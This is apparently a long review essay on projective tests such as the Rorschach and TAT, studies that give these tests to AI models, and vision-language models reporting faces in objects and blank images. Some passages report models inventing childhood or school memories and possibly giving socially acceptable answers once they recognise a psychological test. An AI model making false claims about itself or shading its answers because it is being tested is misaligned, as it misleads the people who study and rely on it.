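The critics' best-supported complaint was that Exner's norms made many healthy people appear disturbed. Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian (1999) tested 123 Californian adults who were not patients. About one in six scored in the pathological range on the schizophrenia index. On average, 21 percent of their answers did not fit the shape of the blot, compared with 7 percent in Exner's norms. The standard deviation in those norms was 5 percentage points, so the average participant scored 2.8 standard deviations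 above the norm for distorted perception. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that 32 other studies of non-patients, taken together, gave similar results.

Exner and his research council at first thought this criticism was largely mistaken. According to Mihura and Meyer, the council's own research then found that the norms were substantially off for many important scores, including those used to assess psychosis. R-PAS adopted new international norms.

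The Thematic Apperception Test was even less standardised. In a survey of nearly 100 psychologists who worked in juvenile and family courts, only 3 percent used any standard scoring system. When researchers scored the stories people told for achievement motivation and repeated the test some weeks later, the two sets of scores usually correlated at around .30. In one study, clinicians who tried to distinguish psychiatric patients from nurses were right 88 percent of the time with the MMPI alone, and 80 percent when they also had the stories. Lilienfeld and colleagues add that some interpretations cannot be refuted. If a meek man tells violent stories, a clinician can say that he is aggressive underneath but afraid to show it.

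Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, replied that the review was slanted and dwelt on misuse. Other defenders argued that stories and questionnaires measure different kinds of motive. A meta-analysis of 36 correlations found an average of only .09 between story and questionnaire measures of achievement motivation. This fits the defenders' theory, but we would also expect it if the stories measured the trait badly.

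The strongest defence of the Rorschach came in *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013), in which Mihura, Meyer and colleagues reviewed research on the 65 main scores in Exner's system. The scores had an average correlation of .27 with outside evidence, such as diagnoses or observers' ratings, and .08 with what people said about themselves. *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?* counts 26 scores with good or excellent support. Twelve had too little data for a meta-analysis.

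A correlation of .27 means that a score accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the outside evidence. According to Mihura and Meyer, the MMPI does no better on average. But the reviewers used only peer-reviewed studies. Lilienfeld and colleagues found that, in research on detecting child sexual abuse with projective tests, published studies reported markedly larger effects than unpublished ones. The true average for the Rorschach may therefore be lower than .27.

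The critics responded in *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015). They found the evidence compelling for four groups of scores related to cognitive ability, cognitive impairment and disordered thinking, which they called the "cognitive quartet". One of the critics, Howard Garb, had called in 1999 for a moratorium on using the Rorschach in clinics and courts. Mihura and Meyer write that the critics have now lifted that call, but the critics, as quoted in *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion*, withdrew it only "so far as it applies to the Cognitive Quartet of Rorschach scores".

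Mihura and colleagues also faced criticism from the other direction. In 2016 Tibon Czopp and Zeligman accepted the favourable results but objected to the method where it had found 13 scores unsupported. Mihura, Meyer and two colleagues replied in *On Conducting Construct Validity Meta-Analyses for the Rorschach* that this criticism misunderstood both their method and their results. Because they defended the unfavourable findings too, the favourable ones are somewhat easier to trust, even though Mihura and Meyer helped to develop R-PAS.

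### What a test of perception can keep

Both sides now accept that the inkblots can reveal disordered thinking, and the evidence for form quality is also strongest for this use. Lilienfeld and colleagues, who criticized the test, accepted that people with schizophrenia give more answers that don't fit the blot. A newer study, *Eye Movements During Pareidolia*, found that people who reported more psychotic symptoms on a questionnaire gave a smaller share of ordinary answers. Most of its other comparisons between the questionnaire and the inkblot scores were not significant.

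Several parts of the procedure are useful even to researchers with no interest in personality. Every person gets the same question, and the inquiry records which part of the image they used and why. Researchers can then use form quality and sound norms to compare an answer with what other people see in the same place. R-PAS examiners limit the number of answers by encouraging a second if someone gives only one and taking the card back after four. In the 1960s Wayne Holtzman developed a set of 45 blots with exactly one answer to each, which removes the advantage of talkativeness, but clinicians largely ignored it. Scorers can avoid the error the Chapmans described by coding each answer without knowing who gave it or what the study predicts.

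Broad conclusions about personality have much weaker support. Exner treated seeing a reflection, such as a parrot looking in a mirror, as a rare response and a sign of narcissism. In the Californian sample, 29 percent of the healthy adults reported at least one reflection, and reviews found no consistent link with narcissism. R-PAS still lists self-centredness as a possible meaning of such answers. The cards are symmetrical, so one half of each blot looks like a reflection of the other.

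## What models say when given inkblots and story pictures

Vision-language models give fluent answers to projective tests. Evidence of over-interpretation has to come from details that the picture doesn't support, because an answer such as "a bat" is not in itself a false report, whether it comes from a person or a model. Researchers who have given these tests to models were mostly interested in personality and collected little evidence of over-interpretation.

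### Ten inkblots and three models

Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, showed the ten Rorschach cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all since superseded. Each model took the test once, through its public interface with default settings. The researchers asked "What might it be?" and then the usual follow-up questions. GPT-4o answered the standard question, but in pilot trials Grok and Gemini did not always name anything concrete, so the researchers told these two to respond as a human test-taker and say what the picture reminded them of.

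Csigó and Cserey then coded the answers by hand, using Exner's system:

| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the ten cards | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Used the whole blot | 13 (87%) | 9 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
| Used a common detail | 2 (13%) | 1 (10%) | 16 (80%) |
| Saw human movement | 7 (47%) | 3 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| Relied on colour alone | 1 (7%) | 0 | 5 (25%) |
| Mentioned people or faces | 7 (47%) | 5 (50%) | 4 (20%) |

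The difference between whole blots and details is large, but each model was run only once. The two researchers agreed on the codes together, so independent scorers might have reached different counts. Only two of the three models were told to act human, which makes comparisons with GPT-4o harder to interpret.

The researchers also gave the transcripts to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to see whether a model could score them. Claude counted Grok's answers correctly, miscounted GPT-4o's and gave no total for Gemini. It also made mistakes about whether movement, colour or something else had prompted the answers.

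Claude and the researchers disagreed even more about what the answers meant. Csigó and Cserey write that in a person, Gemini's five colour-only answers might suggest impulsive emotions, and that the masks and cloaks GPT-4o and Grok reported count towards a paranoia scale in the Hungarian version of the test. Claude rated Gemini's emotions as well controlled and described all three models as harmonious. A recount can correct Claude's totals, but no one has established what five colour-only answers indicate about a model, so neither interpretation has support.

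The researchers' conclusions changed too. In the preprint of *Human Shadows in Machine Minds* (Csigó and Cserey, 2025), they wrote that the models could imitate an "inner world" and suggested that projective tests might become part of safety screening. The main table in the published article has the same counts, but there they take the sounder view that the answers shouldn't be treated as evidence of an inner world.

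### Answers that go beyond the blot

The researchers had told Grok to answer as a human, and it wrote that the second card reminded it of "those artsy projects we did in school". Grok never went to school, so the statement is false, but a school memory fits the role it was given.

GPT-4o had no such instruction, so an invented memory from it would mean more, but the two versions of the study quote its answer to the eighth card differently. In the preprint, GPT-4o writes that the card reminds it of "something from my childhood". In the published article, it mentions shapes "from childhood stories", which need not describe a memory.

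When a model invents a memory, it makes a false statement about itself. To find out whether it also reads too much into the blot, researchers have to compare its answers with the shapes on the card. Form-quality scores measure this fit for people, but Csigó and Cserey don't report them for the models. They also don't report how often the models pointed to a part of the blot that could be seen as the thing they named.

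That second check matters because a model that has answered "a bat" can then write a plausible sentence about wings even if nothing in the blot looks like wings. If it places the wings on an empty part of the card, its description of the picture is false.

Csigó and Cserey also asked GPT-4o to create an image of what it had been thinking, and it produced one for each card. These images add no evidence beyond its answers, since it could have made them from the words in those answers.

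### Cards the models may already know

The Rorschach cards are famous, so a model's training data may include both the pictures and the usual answers. GPT-4o's output included a statement that it knew the test.

In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemini a classic card from the Thematic Apperception Test and asked whether it recognised the picture, what story it would tell, and when and why someone had made the card. Gemini correctly identified it as card 12F, which shows a young woman with an older, hooded woman behind her, and listed common interpretations.

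However, Gemini's answer also named GenPT, the researchers' own new method. Gemini probably had access to their earlier chats or other information about the project, so this was not a clean test of what it remembered from training. Such access would explain why it mentioned projective testing, but it less obviously explains the correct card number. Gemini may well have memorised this card, but one card isn't enough to tell how common memorisation is.

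To avoid it, Wang and colleagues used image generators to make 28 new story scenes and 13 new inkblots, which psychologists and art experts reviewed. They also wrote 97 unfinished sentences. Each session uses 8 scenes, 10 inkblots and 20 sentences.

New pictures prevent a model from recognising a card, but the model may still know the usual answers. The new inkblots follow the design of the original ten, and the instructions to the image generator included the intended likeness, such as "a large, winged creature like a bat or moth". A model that has learned that people see bats in inkblots could answer "a bat" while barely using the image.

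### Models as scorers

In GenPT, a model playing an assigned character first describes the inkblots, tells stories about the scenes and completes the sentences. A small language model then acts as the "Interpreter", which turns these texts into scores, and as the "Diagnostician", which uses the scores to estimate the character's personality or risk of depression and suicide.

One of the inkblot scores is meant to capture clear thinking and a grip on reality:

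score = 2P + O − (U + 3D + W)

P is the number of answers that many people give. O, U and D are the numbers of answers with ordinary, unusual and distorted form quality, and W is a weighted count of illogical answers. The Interpreter's prompt contains only the card numbers and the text of the answers, so the Interpreter can judge whether "a bat" sounds like a normal answer to an inkblot but not whether this blot looks like a bat. A model that gave conventional answers without looking at the cards could score well.

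In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on seven of the classic cards. Each model told nine stories about each card, three for each of three wordings of the instruction, and each in a new conversation. This produced 63 stories per model and 945 in all. The researchers showed their scorers the pictures.

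The scorers rated each story from 1 to 7 on eight scales, which cover how maturely it portrays people and their relationships. To choose the scorers, Dzega and colleagues looked for models that agreed with one another, then compared their ratings with those of trained people on 90 example stories. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. These models' ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.59 to 0.66 points on average, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.68. This agreement is good enough to compare large groups of stories, but Dzega and colleagues overstate it when they call the scorers "highly consistent" with human experts.

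The stories scored highest, between 6.2 and 6.4 on average, for understanding why people act as they do, for complex characters and for a coherent sense of self. They scored lowest, between 4.9 and 5.5, for handling aggression, self-esteem and moral standards. Dzega and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to avoid hostile content, or that the models recognise the task as a psychological test and give socially acceptable answers. They acknowledge that the models might instead be worse at writing about such conflicts, and that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

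The lowest scores went to a card showing a figure huddled on the floor beside a gun and a card showing a silhouette against a bright window. People also tell darker stories about these cards, so the pictures seem to have influenced what the models wrote. However, a model that had memorised typical stories about the cards would show the same pattern. Dzega and colleagues propose comparing the original cards with new ones, which would help distinguish these two explanations. Asking for the same stories without any picture would show how much the images contribute.

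GPT-5 had the highest overall average, at 6.7, and Llama 3.2 90B the lowest, at 5.1. Dzega and colleagues report that newer and larger models did better within every family, but their figures include exceptions. GPT-4.1 scored 5.8, below the older GPT-4o mini at 5.9, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6.0, below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 6.2. The four models that scored the stories were also among those tested, so GPT-5 helped score its own. The ranking may also partly reflect writing skill, since rich and coherent stories score higher on the scales.

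### Do the answers reveal a personality?

The argument for reading a personality into a model's answers depends on consistency. If a model repeats the same themes when the wording and setting change, the themes can't come from the prompt alone. The stories Dzega and colleagues collected give the argument some support, because changing the instruction made a detectable difference on only two of the eight scales.

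In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) found stronger consistency without using pictures. They addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients, and the models described their early training as a chaotic childhood and later training as punishment. In the July 2026 version, which covers 525 sessions, these themes persisted when the researchers removed the earlier conversation. Related themes also appeared in a performance review unrelated to therapy.

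But how anxious the models appeared depended on the therapist's manner. Khadangi and colleagues gave them a standard seven-question anxiety scale. Scores that would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person appeared in 80 percent of sessions with a warm therapist, 96 percent with one who used a cognitive therapy style, and none with one who was neutral or set firm boundaries. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client. The other three models did consistently return to the same themes, but an anxiety score that depends this much on the therapist's tone doesn't measure a stable trait.

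GenPT is a test of something else, namely whether projective answers can recover a character that the researchers assigned. Wang and colleagues used 15 anime characters with personality labels from an online database, and 15 profiles of people with different levels of depression and suicide risk. They compared GenPT, run with three different scoring models, with ordinary questionnaires:

| | Questionnaire | GenPT with Qwen3 | GenPT with Phi-4-mini | GenPT with Intern-S1 |
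|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five trait levels correct | 37% | 33% | 24% | 29% |
| Letters wrong in a four-letter personality type | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Depression levels correct (of 15) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Suicide risk levels correct (of 15) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The questionnaires did better than GenPT on personality, but GenPT did better on depression and, with two of the three scorers, on suicide risk. The suicide risk result is weak evidence, because GenPT led by a few profiles over a questionnaire that did worse than random guessing. With four possible risk levels, guessing would get almost 4 of 15 profiles right on average.

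Wang and colleagues also argue that GenPT resists socially desirable answering. They repeated the tests as part of a job interview and in a confidential counselling room. Of the answers that changed on the suicide questionnaire, 71 percent moved in the healthy direction in the job interview and 88 percent did in the counselling room. GenPT showed no such consistent shift across scorers.

But its risk ratings in these settings agreed with its original ratings at about chance level or worse, with agreement scores between −0.42 and 0.05, where 1 is perfect. Random ratings would also show no consistent direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the small number of profiles. They may be right, but then the sample is also too small to show that GenPT resists the bias.

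The scoring model could matter more than the answers. Three models scored the same answers to measure how much GenPT's depression ratings changed when the characters first went through a supportive counselling conversation. The ratings changed by an average of 0.80 levels with Qwen3 as the scorer and 0.07 with Intern-S1, and did not change with Phi-4-mini.

Questionnaires have their own problem, which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured in 56 language models. A personality scale can include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. If θ is the trait, b the tendency to agree and m the midpoint of the scale, the average ratings are

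ordinary items = θ + b

reversed items = 2m − θ + b

The trait score is m plus half the difference between the two averages. The tendency to agree is half their sum, minus m. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to every item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a tendency to agree of 1.

Meyer and colleagues found that this kind of response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of those between people. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but did not disappear. Inkblot and story tests avoid this problem because they have no rating scale. But they also have no reversed items, so researchers can't use the same calculation to separate a model's answering habits from a trait.

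A personality score should also predict what a model does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questionnaires in 11 models. Models' answers to questions about a specific behaviour, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game, had an average correlation of 0.40 with what they then did in tasks on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others' opinions. Big Five scores had almost no relation to behaviour in the same tasks. When the specific questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation persisted for honesty but collapsed for giving in to others. None of the three projective studies compared a model's answers with its behaviour in a separate task, so they don't show whether what a model sees in an inkblot predicts how it will act.

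## Faces in objects: whether the answer depends on the face-like pattern

Photographs of objects that look like faces let researchers test whether a model's answer depends on the likeness. They can destroy the likeness in the face-like part of the picture and ask the same question again. If the model answers "human" just as often, its answer didn't depend on the likeness. Researchers can't run this test with an inkblot because they have no version of the card without the "bat".

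### Where the photographs come from

Hamilton and colleagues built the FacesInThings dataset for *Seeing Faces in Things* by searching LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, for phrases such as "pareidolia" and "accidental faces". They removed pictures of real people and animals, then drew a box around each illusory face and noted what it looked like. Only 47 percent of the faces are labeled accidental rather than designed, so many of the objects were probably designed to have a face. For such an object, "a cartoon face" can be a true presence claim. The search tool used CLIP to match phrases with images, so CLIP influenced which photographs researchers later used to test it.

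Villani and Maiello (2026) report in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images* that a single person rated how hard each face was to spot. They showed 75 of the photographs and 25 control images to seven people, who found the "easy" faces more often and faster than the "hard" ones. The seven also rated how face-like each picture looked, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.70. One person's sense of how visible a face is therefore seems to hold for others. Agreement on whether a face looks human or animal is a separate question, and it matters because tests of models use those labels as the human standard.

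### Why face detectors miss most of them

Face detectors, which draw boxes around faces instead of answering in words, rarely detect faces in these pictures. Chen and colleagues ran the detector RetinaFace on 4,522 of the face-like regions, and it detected a face in 51 of them (1.1 percent).

Hamilton and colleagues looked for training that would make RetinaFace respond more to illusory faces. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the marked faces and ranks them above its false detections. After extra training on human faces, two versions of the detector scored 9.8 and 3.6 percent on illusory faces. Training on animal faces raised the scores to 16.7 and 15.4 percent, and training on illusory faces to 33.9 and 27.1 percent. Adding blur, noise or fog to the human faces helped only slightly.

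The researchers write that training on animal faces closed about half the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. That is true of the second version, but in the first it closed only 29 percent. They suggest that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to spot animals. The experiment shows that a detector trained on a wider range of faces finds more faces in objects, but it can't tell us much about evolution.

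### A peak at medium complexity

*Seeing Faces in Things* also includes two mathematical models of why we don't see faces everywhere. The simpler one to follow treats a face as M parts, each of which has to appear in its own region. Features of each kind turn up in a region at random, λ of them on average. A region passes if it contains exactly one feature of the right kind, which has probability λ·exp(−λ), and none of the M − 1 wrong kinds, which has probability exp(−(M − 1)λ). All M regions have to pass, so

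P(face) = [λ·exp(−λ) × exp(−(M − 1)λ)]ᴹ = λᴹ·exp(−M²λ)

This probability is highest when λ = 1/M, where a region contains one feature of any kind on average. For a face with two eyes, a nose and a mouth, M is 4 and the peak is at λ = 0.25. An accidental face is about 25 times less likely at λ = 0.05 than at the peak, because parts are missing, and over 600 times less likely at λ = 1, because almost every region contains something that doesn't belong.

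Hamilton and colleagues tested the prediction by asking people to count the faces in noise images that ranged from smooth to very fine. People reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, and so did the detectors with extra training. The same reasoning implies that anything that detects faces by matching parts to a template should find none in a patch of plain colour.

### Taking the face away

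Chen and colleagues had six models sort each picture into one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. All six have public weights and are small enough to run on a laptop. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM generate text. Two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, choose from a list of texts. The sixth, a vision transformer (ViT), has no language component. It compares a picture's features with the average features of the pictures in each category and picks the nearest.

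For the main comparison the researchers took 400 photographs with faces that the annotations class as non-human, and made three controls from each:

- The background crop is a square from elsewhere in the same photograph. It keeps the setting and lighting but contains no marked face.
- The shuffled version cuts the face-like region into 64 tiles and rearranges them. Colours and small details survive, but the layout does not.
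- The colour patch fills the region with its average colour, which leaves no pattern at all.

They define pareidolic selectivity as the share of face-like regions that a model calls human minus the share of controls it calls human. It is positive if the face-like pattern makes the answer "human" more likely, near zero if the pattern makes no difference, and negative if the pattern makes that answer less likely.

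The table shows results for prompts that described the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face" and "an animal face". The last column comes from a separate set of photographs of real people, and the researchers did not test two of the models on that set.

| Called human (%) | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Colour patch | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
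| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | – |
| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | – |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL give similar results on the face-like regions but behave in opposite ways on the controls. LLaVA-1.5's selectivity is 59 − 25 = 34 percentage points against the shuffled version (95 percent interval 28 to 40) and 59 points against the colour patch. Qwen2-VL's is −8 points against the shuffled version and −49 against the colour patch. It labelled all 400 colour patches human, although a template matcher would have found nothing in them.

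Qwen2-VL's answers still depended on the pictures. Across the whole dataset, it answered "human" for 75 percent of the faces annotated as human-like and 51 percent of the others. "Human" seems to be its default answer, but a picture with some content can change it.

LLaVA-1.5 still called a quarter of the shuffled regions human, so colours and small details may account for part of its rate. The 64 tiles can also cut through an "eye", because they are much smaller than the quarters in the study by Sharma and colleagues, which left "eyes" and "mouths" mostly whole. The 34-point drop therefore shows that LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on something larger than a tile, which could be a whole eye rather than the arrangement of a face.

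SmolVLM's selectivity against the shuffled version is only 4.5 points, but it couldn't have exceeded 4.8, because the model called only 4.8 percent of the face-like regions human. The measures from signal detection theory avoid this limit. If we count "human" as a yes and apply the log-linear correction, d′ is about 1.0 for SmolVLM and 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5, so the two models separate face-like regions from shuffled ones about equally well. SmolVLM has a much stricter criterion for answering "human", about 2.2 compared with 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5. Its d′ is a rough estimate, since it called only one of the 400 shuffled regions human.

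CLIP labeled shuffled regions as human more often than intact ones, and the ViT-B/32 version labeled them as human more often than it did real faces. CLIP might have been responding to the edges of the tiles, so Chen and colleagues also blurred the regions heavily or scrambled them in a way that leaves no edges. CLIP labeled 84 to 98 percent of these as human. It has to choose a label from its list, so it can choose one that matches poorly. Sharma and colleagues found that shuffling has the opposite effect in people.

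### A face as a human face

A model can misidentify the kind of face even when its answer depends on the face-like pattern. LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 45 percent of the faces annotated as animal. Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn the word "face" from captions in which it nearly always refers to a person.

They checked this in CLIP by measuring how similar the text "a face" is to each category text. In the larger version, its similarity is 0.915 to "a human face" and 0.869 to "an animal face". In the smaller version, the figures are 0.946 and 0.917, a narrower gap, and this version also answered "human" less often for intact regions. That fits their explanation, but with two models it could easily be a coincidence. They also point out that the ViT, which learned no words, rarely answered "human". However, the ViT sorted pictures by their similarity to labelled examples from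 the same dataset, and most of those examples are not human-like, so its low rate may have nothing to do with language.

### Rewording the categories

The same pictures gave very different results when Chen and colleagues changed only the text. They used three prompts for the generative models. The first listed only the five category names. The second, used for the table above, explained each name as a kind of face. The third also mentioned that the picture may contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. They gave CLIP similar texts, one for each category, and in a further test gave it four for each.

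| Called human (%) | Face-like region | Shuffled | Colour patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, names only | 11.0 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, kinds of face | 59.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, face-like pattern mentioned | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, names only | 8.8 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, kinds of face | 51.2 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, face-like pattern mentioned | 80.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
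| CLIP ViT-B/32, one text per category | 18.8 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, four texts per category | 36.2 | 22.0 | 0.0 |

When the prompt gave only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 called about as many colour patches human as face-like regions. It became selective when the prompt described the categories as kinds of face, but lost that selectivity when the prompt mentioned a face-like pattern. SmolVLM was the exception among the generative models, calling between 4 and 6 percent of the face-like regions human with every prompt, and almost none of the controls.

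Some of the rise under the third prompt is legitimate, because more of the regions qualify as "human" if the word includes human-like patterns. But a wider definition can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 called every colour patch human under this prompt. Choosing the wording that produced the most "human" answers would have meant choosing the one that made LLaVA-1.5's answers least informative.

The wording of the "other" category made a large difference for CLIP. When the category had a single text, "none of the above", CLIP chose it for only 0.5 percent of the shuffled regions in the full dataset. The four-text version names concrete things such as household objects or a texture, though it also describes them as having no face. CLIP chose it for 62 percent of the shuffled regions and 98 percent of the colour patches. When the text was "not a face", CLIP ViT-B/32 classified 86 percent of the colour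 patches as human.

The four-text set doesn't isolate the effect of "other", because the researchers also rewrote the texts for the face categories. The "human" texts included phrases such as "two eyes and a mouth forming a face", which may explain why CLIP labeled more of the intact regions human. The set also fixes the problem only partly, since the larger CLIP still labeled 58 percent of the regions human after scrambling without tile edges, compared with 36 percent of the intact ones.

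CLIP ViT-B/32 recognised 97 percent of the photographs of real people when the text for "other" was "not a face", and 70 percent with the four-text set. Someone who tuned the texts only on real faces would therefore have chosen "not a face", even though with that text the model labelled most plain colours human.

### Is it only the forced choice?

The answer "human" doesn't have to mean that a person is there, and the prompt included an instruction to choose the single best category if uncertain.

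Chen and colleagues therefore asked the three generative models to describe 20 colour patches and 20 shuffled regions in a few words. On the colour patches, LLaVA-1.5 described a wall and SmolVLM a solid colour. Qwen2-VL described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall and a window, and never mentioned the colour. The forced choice therefore doesn't explain Qwen2-VL's answers on the colour patches.

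The forced choice explains much of the result for shuffled regions. Qwen2-VL called 59 percent of them human when it had to choose, but it mentioned a face or person in only one of the 20 free descriptions and usually described a mosaic or a pattern. The researchers did not include intact regions in the free-description test, so we can't tell from it how often the models would mention a person in an outlet or a handbag without being prompted.

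The researchers also gave Qwen2-VL the same prompts without any image. It answered "human" when the categories were kinds of face, even after they moved "human" to the end of the list, and it described the same person in the same room. When given only the category names, it chose whichever came last. Qwen2-VL seems to have gotten no more information from a blank patch than from no image.

### What kind of training makes a network respond to the face

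While Hamilton and colleagues varied the faces a detector saw in training, Gupta and Dobs (2025) varied the training task in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*. They trained five networks of the same design on different tasks, such as recognising individual people, sorting objects into categories, or both. None was trained on illusory faces. The researchers then covered parts of 32 pictures of illusory faces to find which pixels made each network more likely to classify the picture as a face.

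In the network that had learned both to recognise individuals and to categorise objects, an average of 72 percent of the pixels in the "eye" areas supported the answer "face". In the other four networks, the average was between 42 and 52 percent. Gupta and Dobs conclude that people may see faces in things because our visual system has to do both tasks.

Gupta and Dobs's comparison with brain recordings supports the need for object categorisation but not for face recognition. Networks that had learned to categorise objects matched the recordings better, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the others. Adding face recognition did not improve the match further, though they had expected it to. The evidence that both tasks are needed therefore comes mainly from the "eyes" in 32 pictures. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the "eyes" affected monkeys' face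 cells far more than people's ratings, so relying on them may not be especially human. Shuffling the pictures would show whether the network needs the layout of a face, as people do.

An image encoder can also add structure that isn't in the image. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, fed white noise to encoders trained on images without captions. The features of one of them, DINOv3, formed smooth waves across the image. On ordinary photographs, the directions responsible for these waves accounted for most of the variation in DINOv3's features, which made it harder to group the parts of an object. When the researchers scaled down these directions, a standard method using the medium-sized model's features located the main object in 68 percent of one set of photographs, up from 43 percent.

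Lin and colleagues traced the wave patterns to a training task in which the encoder predicts the features of hidden parts of an image. They call the effect pareidolia, but the waves don't look like anything in particular. They studied features rather than verbal answers, so their work doesn't show that the waves lead a model to report a face.

### When models see less than people do

Some models miss likenesses that people can see. Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026), in *Diamonds in the Sky*, cut 250 cloud shapes out of 50 photographs. CLIP and OneFormer, a model that outlines and labels objects, found no animal in any of the shapes. The researchers also asked people which of nine animals they could see in some of the clouds. People chose at least one animal in 46 percent of the 304 responses.

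To predict what people would see, Horovicz and colleagues used an image generator to make each cloud look more like each of the nine animals. The idea is that a cloud already looks like a horse if a small change is enough to make it recognisable as one. They kept a result only if OneFormer recognised the animal and the picture still closely resembled the original cloud. Of 2,250 attempts, 60 passed.

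The method worked a little better than chance. It made 456 predictions about what a particular person would see in a particular cloud, and 49 of them (11 percent) were right. Random predictions would have been right about 6.5 percent of the time, because that is how often people reported any given animal.

The researchers then showed people short videos in which the cloud turned into the predicted animal and back again. Afterwards, 138 of the 456 predictions matched what people reported, and reports of animals that the method had not predicted fell from 129 to 111. These results illustrate how strongly a hint affects what people see in an ambiguous shape. They don't make the predictions more accurate, because the videos had just shown people what to look for.

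Horovicz and colleagues describe the models' performance on the original clouds as a complete failure. That is fair if the question is what the cloud resembles, but "a cloud" is the right answer to what is in the picture.

SmolVLM raises the same problem. Chen and colleagues credit it with distinguishing illusory faces from real ones, much as the annotators did. But the annotators had marked a face in every face-like region, and SmolVLM assigned only 14 percent of these regions to any of the four kinds of face, compared with 81 to 88 percent for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and the ViT. SmolVLM avoids reporting people who aren't there, apparently because it misses most of the likenesses too. A model that does this would score well on a test that counts only false reports of people.

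### Larger and newer models

The six models Chen and colleagues tested are all small and well behind the leading models of 2026. No published study appears to have run the same face controls on the leading models. The nearest evidence, from other kinds of picture, suggests that the problem is not limited to small models.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) covers classic visual illusions, such as pairs of lines that look unequal but are equal. The researchers edited the pictures, in some cases so that the correct answer changed. A model that looks at the picture should change its answer when the correct answer changes and keep it otherwise. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models from 2025 often gave the same answer in both cases. The researchers attribute this partly to the models recalling the well-known answers to famous illusions. An electrical outlet that looks like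 a face has no such standard answer, so these results may overstate how badly the same models would do on illusory faces.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested whether models would report an essential part of an object as visible after it had been edited out of a picture. The models could identify the part in the original pictures, but often still reported it as visible after the edit, and more reasoning did not prevent this. The researchers conclude that the models are deeply convinced that the missing part is there. The answers can't show this, because a model could also give them based on how nearly all objects of that kind look, without judging what this particular picture shows.

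The test by Chen and colleagues uses only a model's answers, so anyone with access to a closed model could run it. New photographs would be better than FacesInThings, which has been public since 2024 and may be in newer models' training data.

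## Answers to noise, blank and missing images

When a model names an object after being given random noise, a plain grey rectangle or no image at all, it must be relying on something other than visual resemblance, such as the question or its training. Research on these errors began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories.

### Images evolved to fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced pictures that people could not recognise but that classifiers labelled with up to 99.99 percent confidence. One picture looked like static to people, but a classifier labelled it a lion.

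An evolutionary algorithm produced these pictures. It started with random images, ran them through the classifier, and kept the image that scored the highest confidence for each category. It then made small random changes to the images it had kept and repeated the process for many generations. In one version, each pixel could change independently, and the resulting images looked like static. They worked well on a network that recognised handwritten digits, but for only some of the categories in a network trained on photographs. In another version, the algorithm evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, and these patterns fooled the photograph network more often.

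Evolved static is very different from random noise, even if they look alike. Suppose a classifier's score for "lion" is a weighted sum of an image's n pixel values:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

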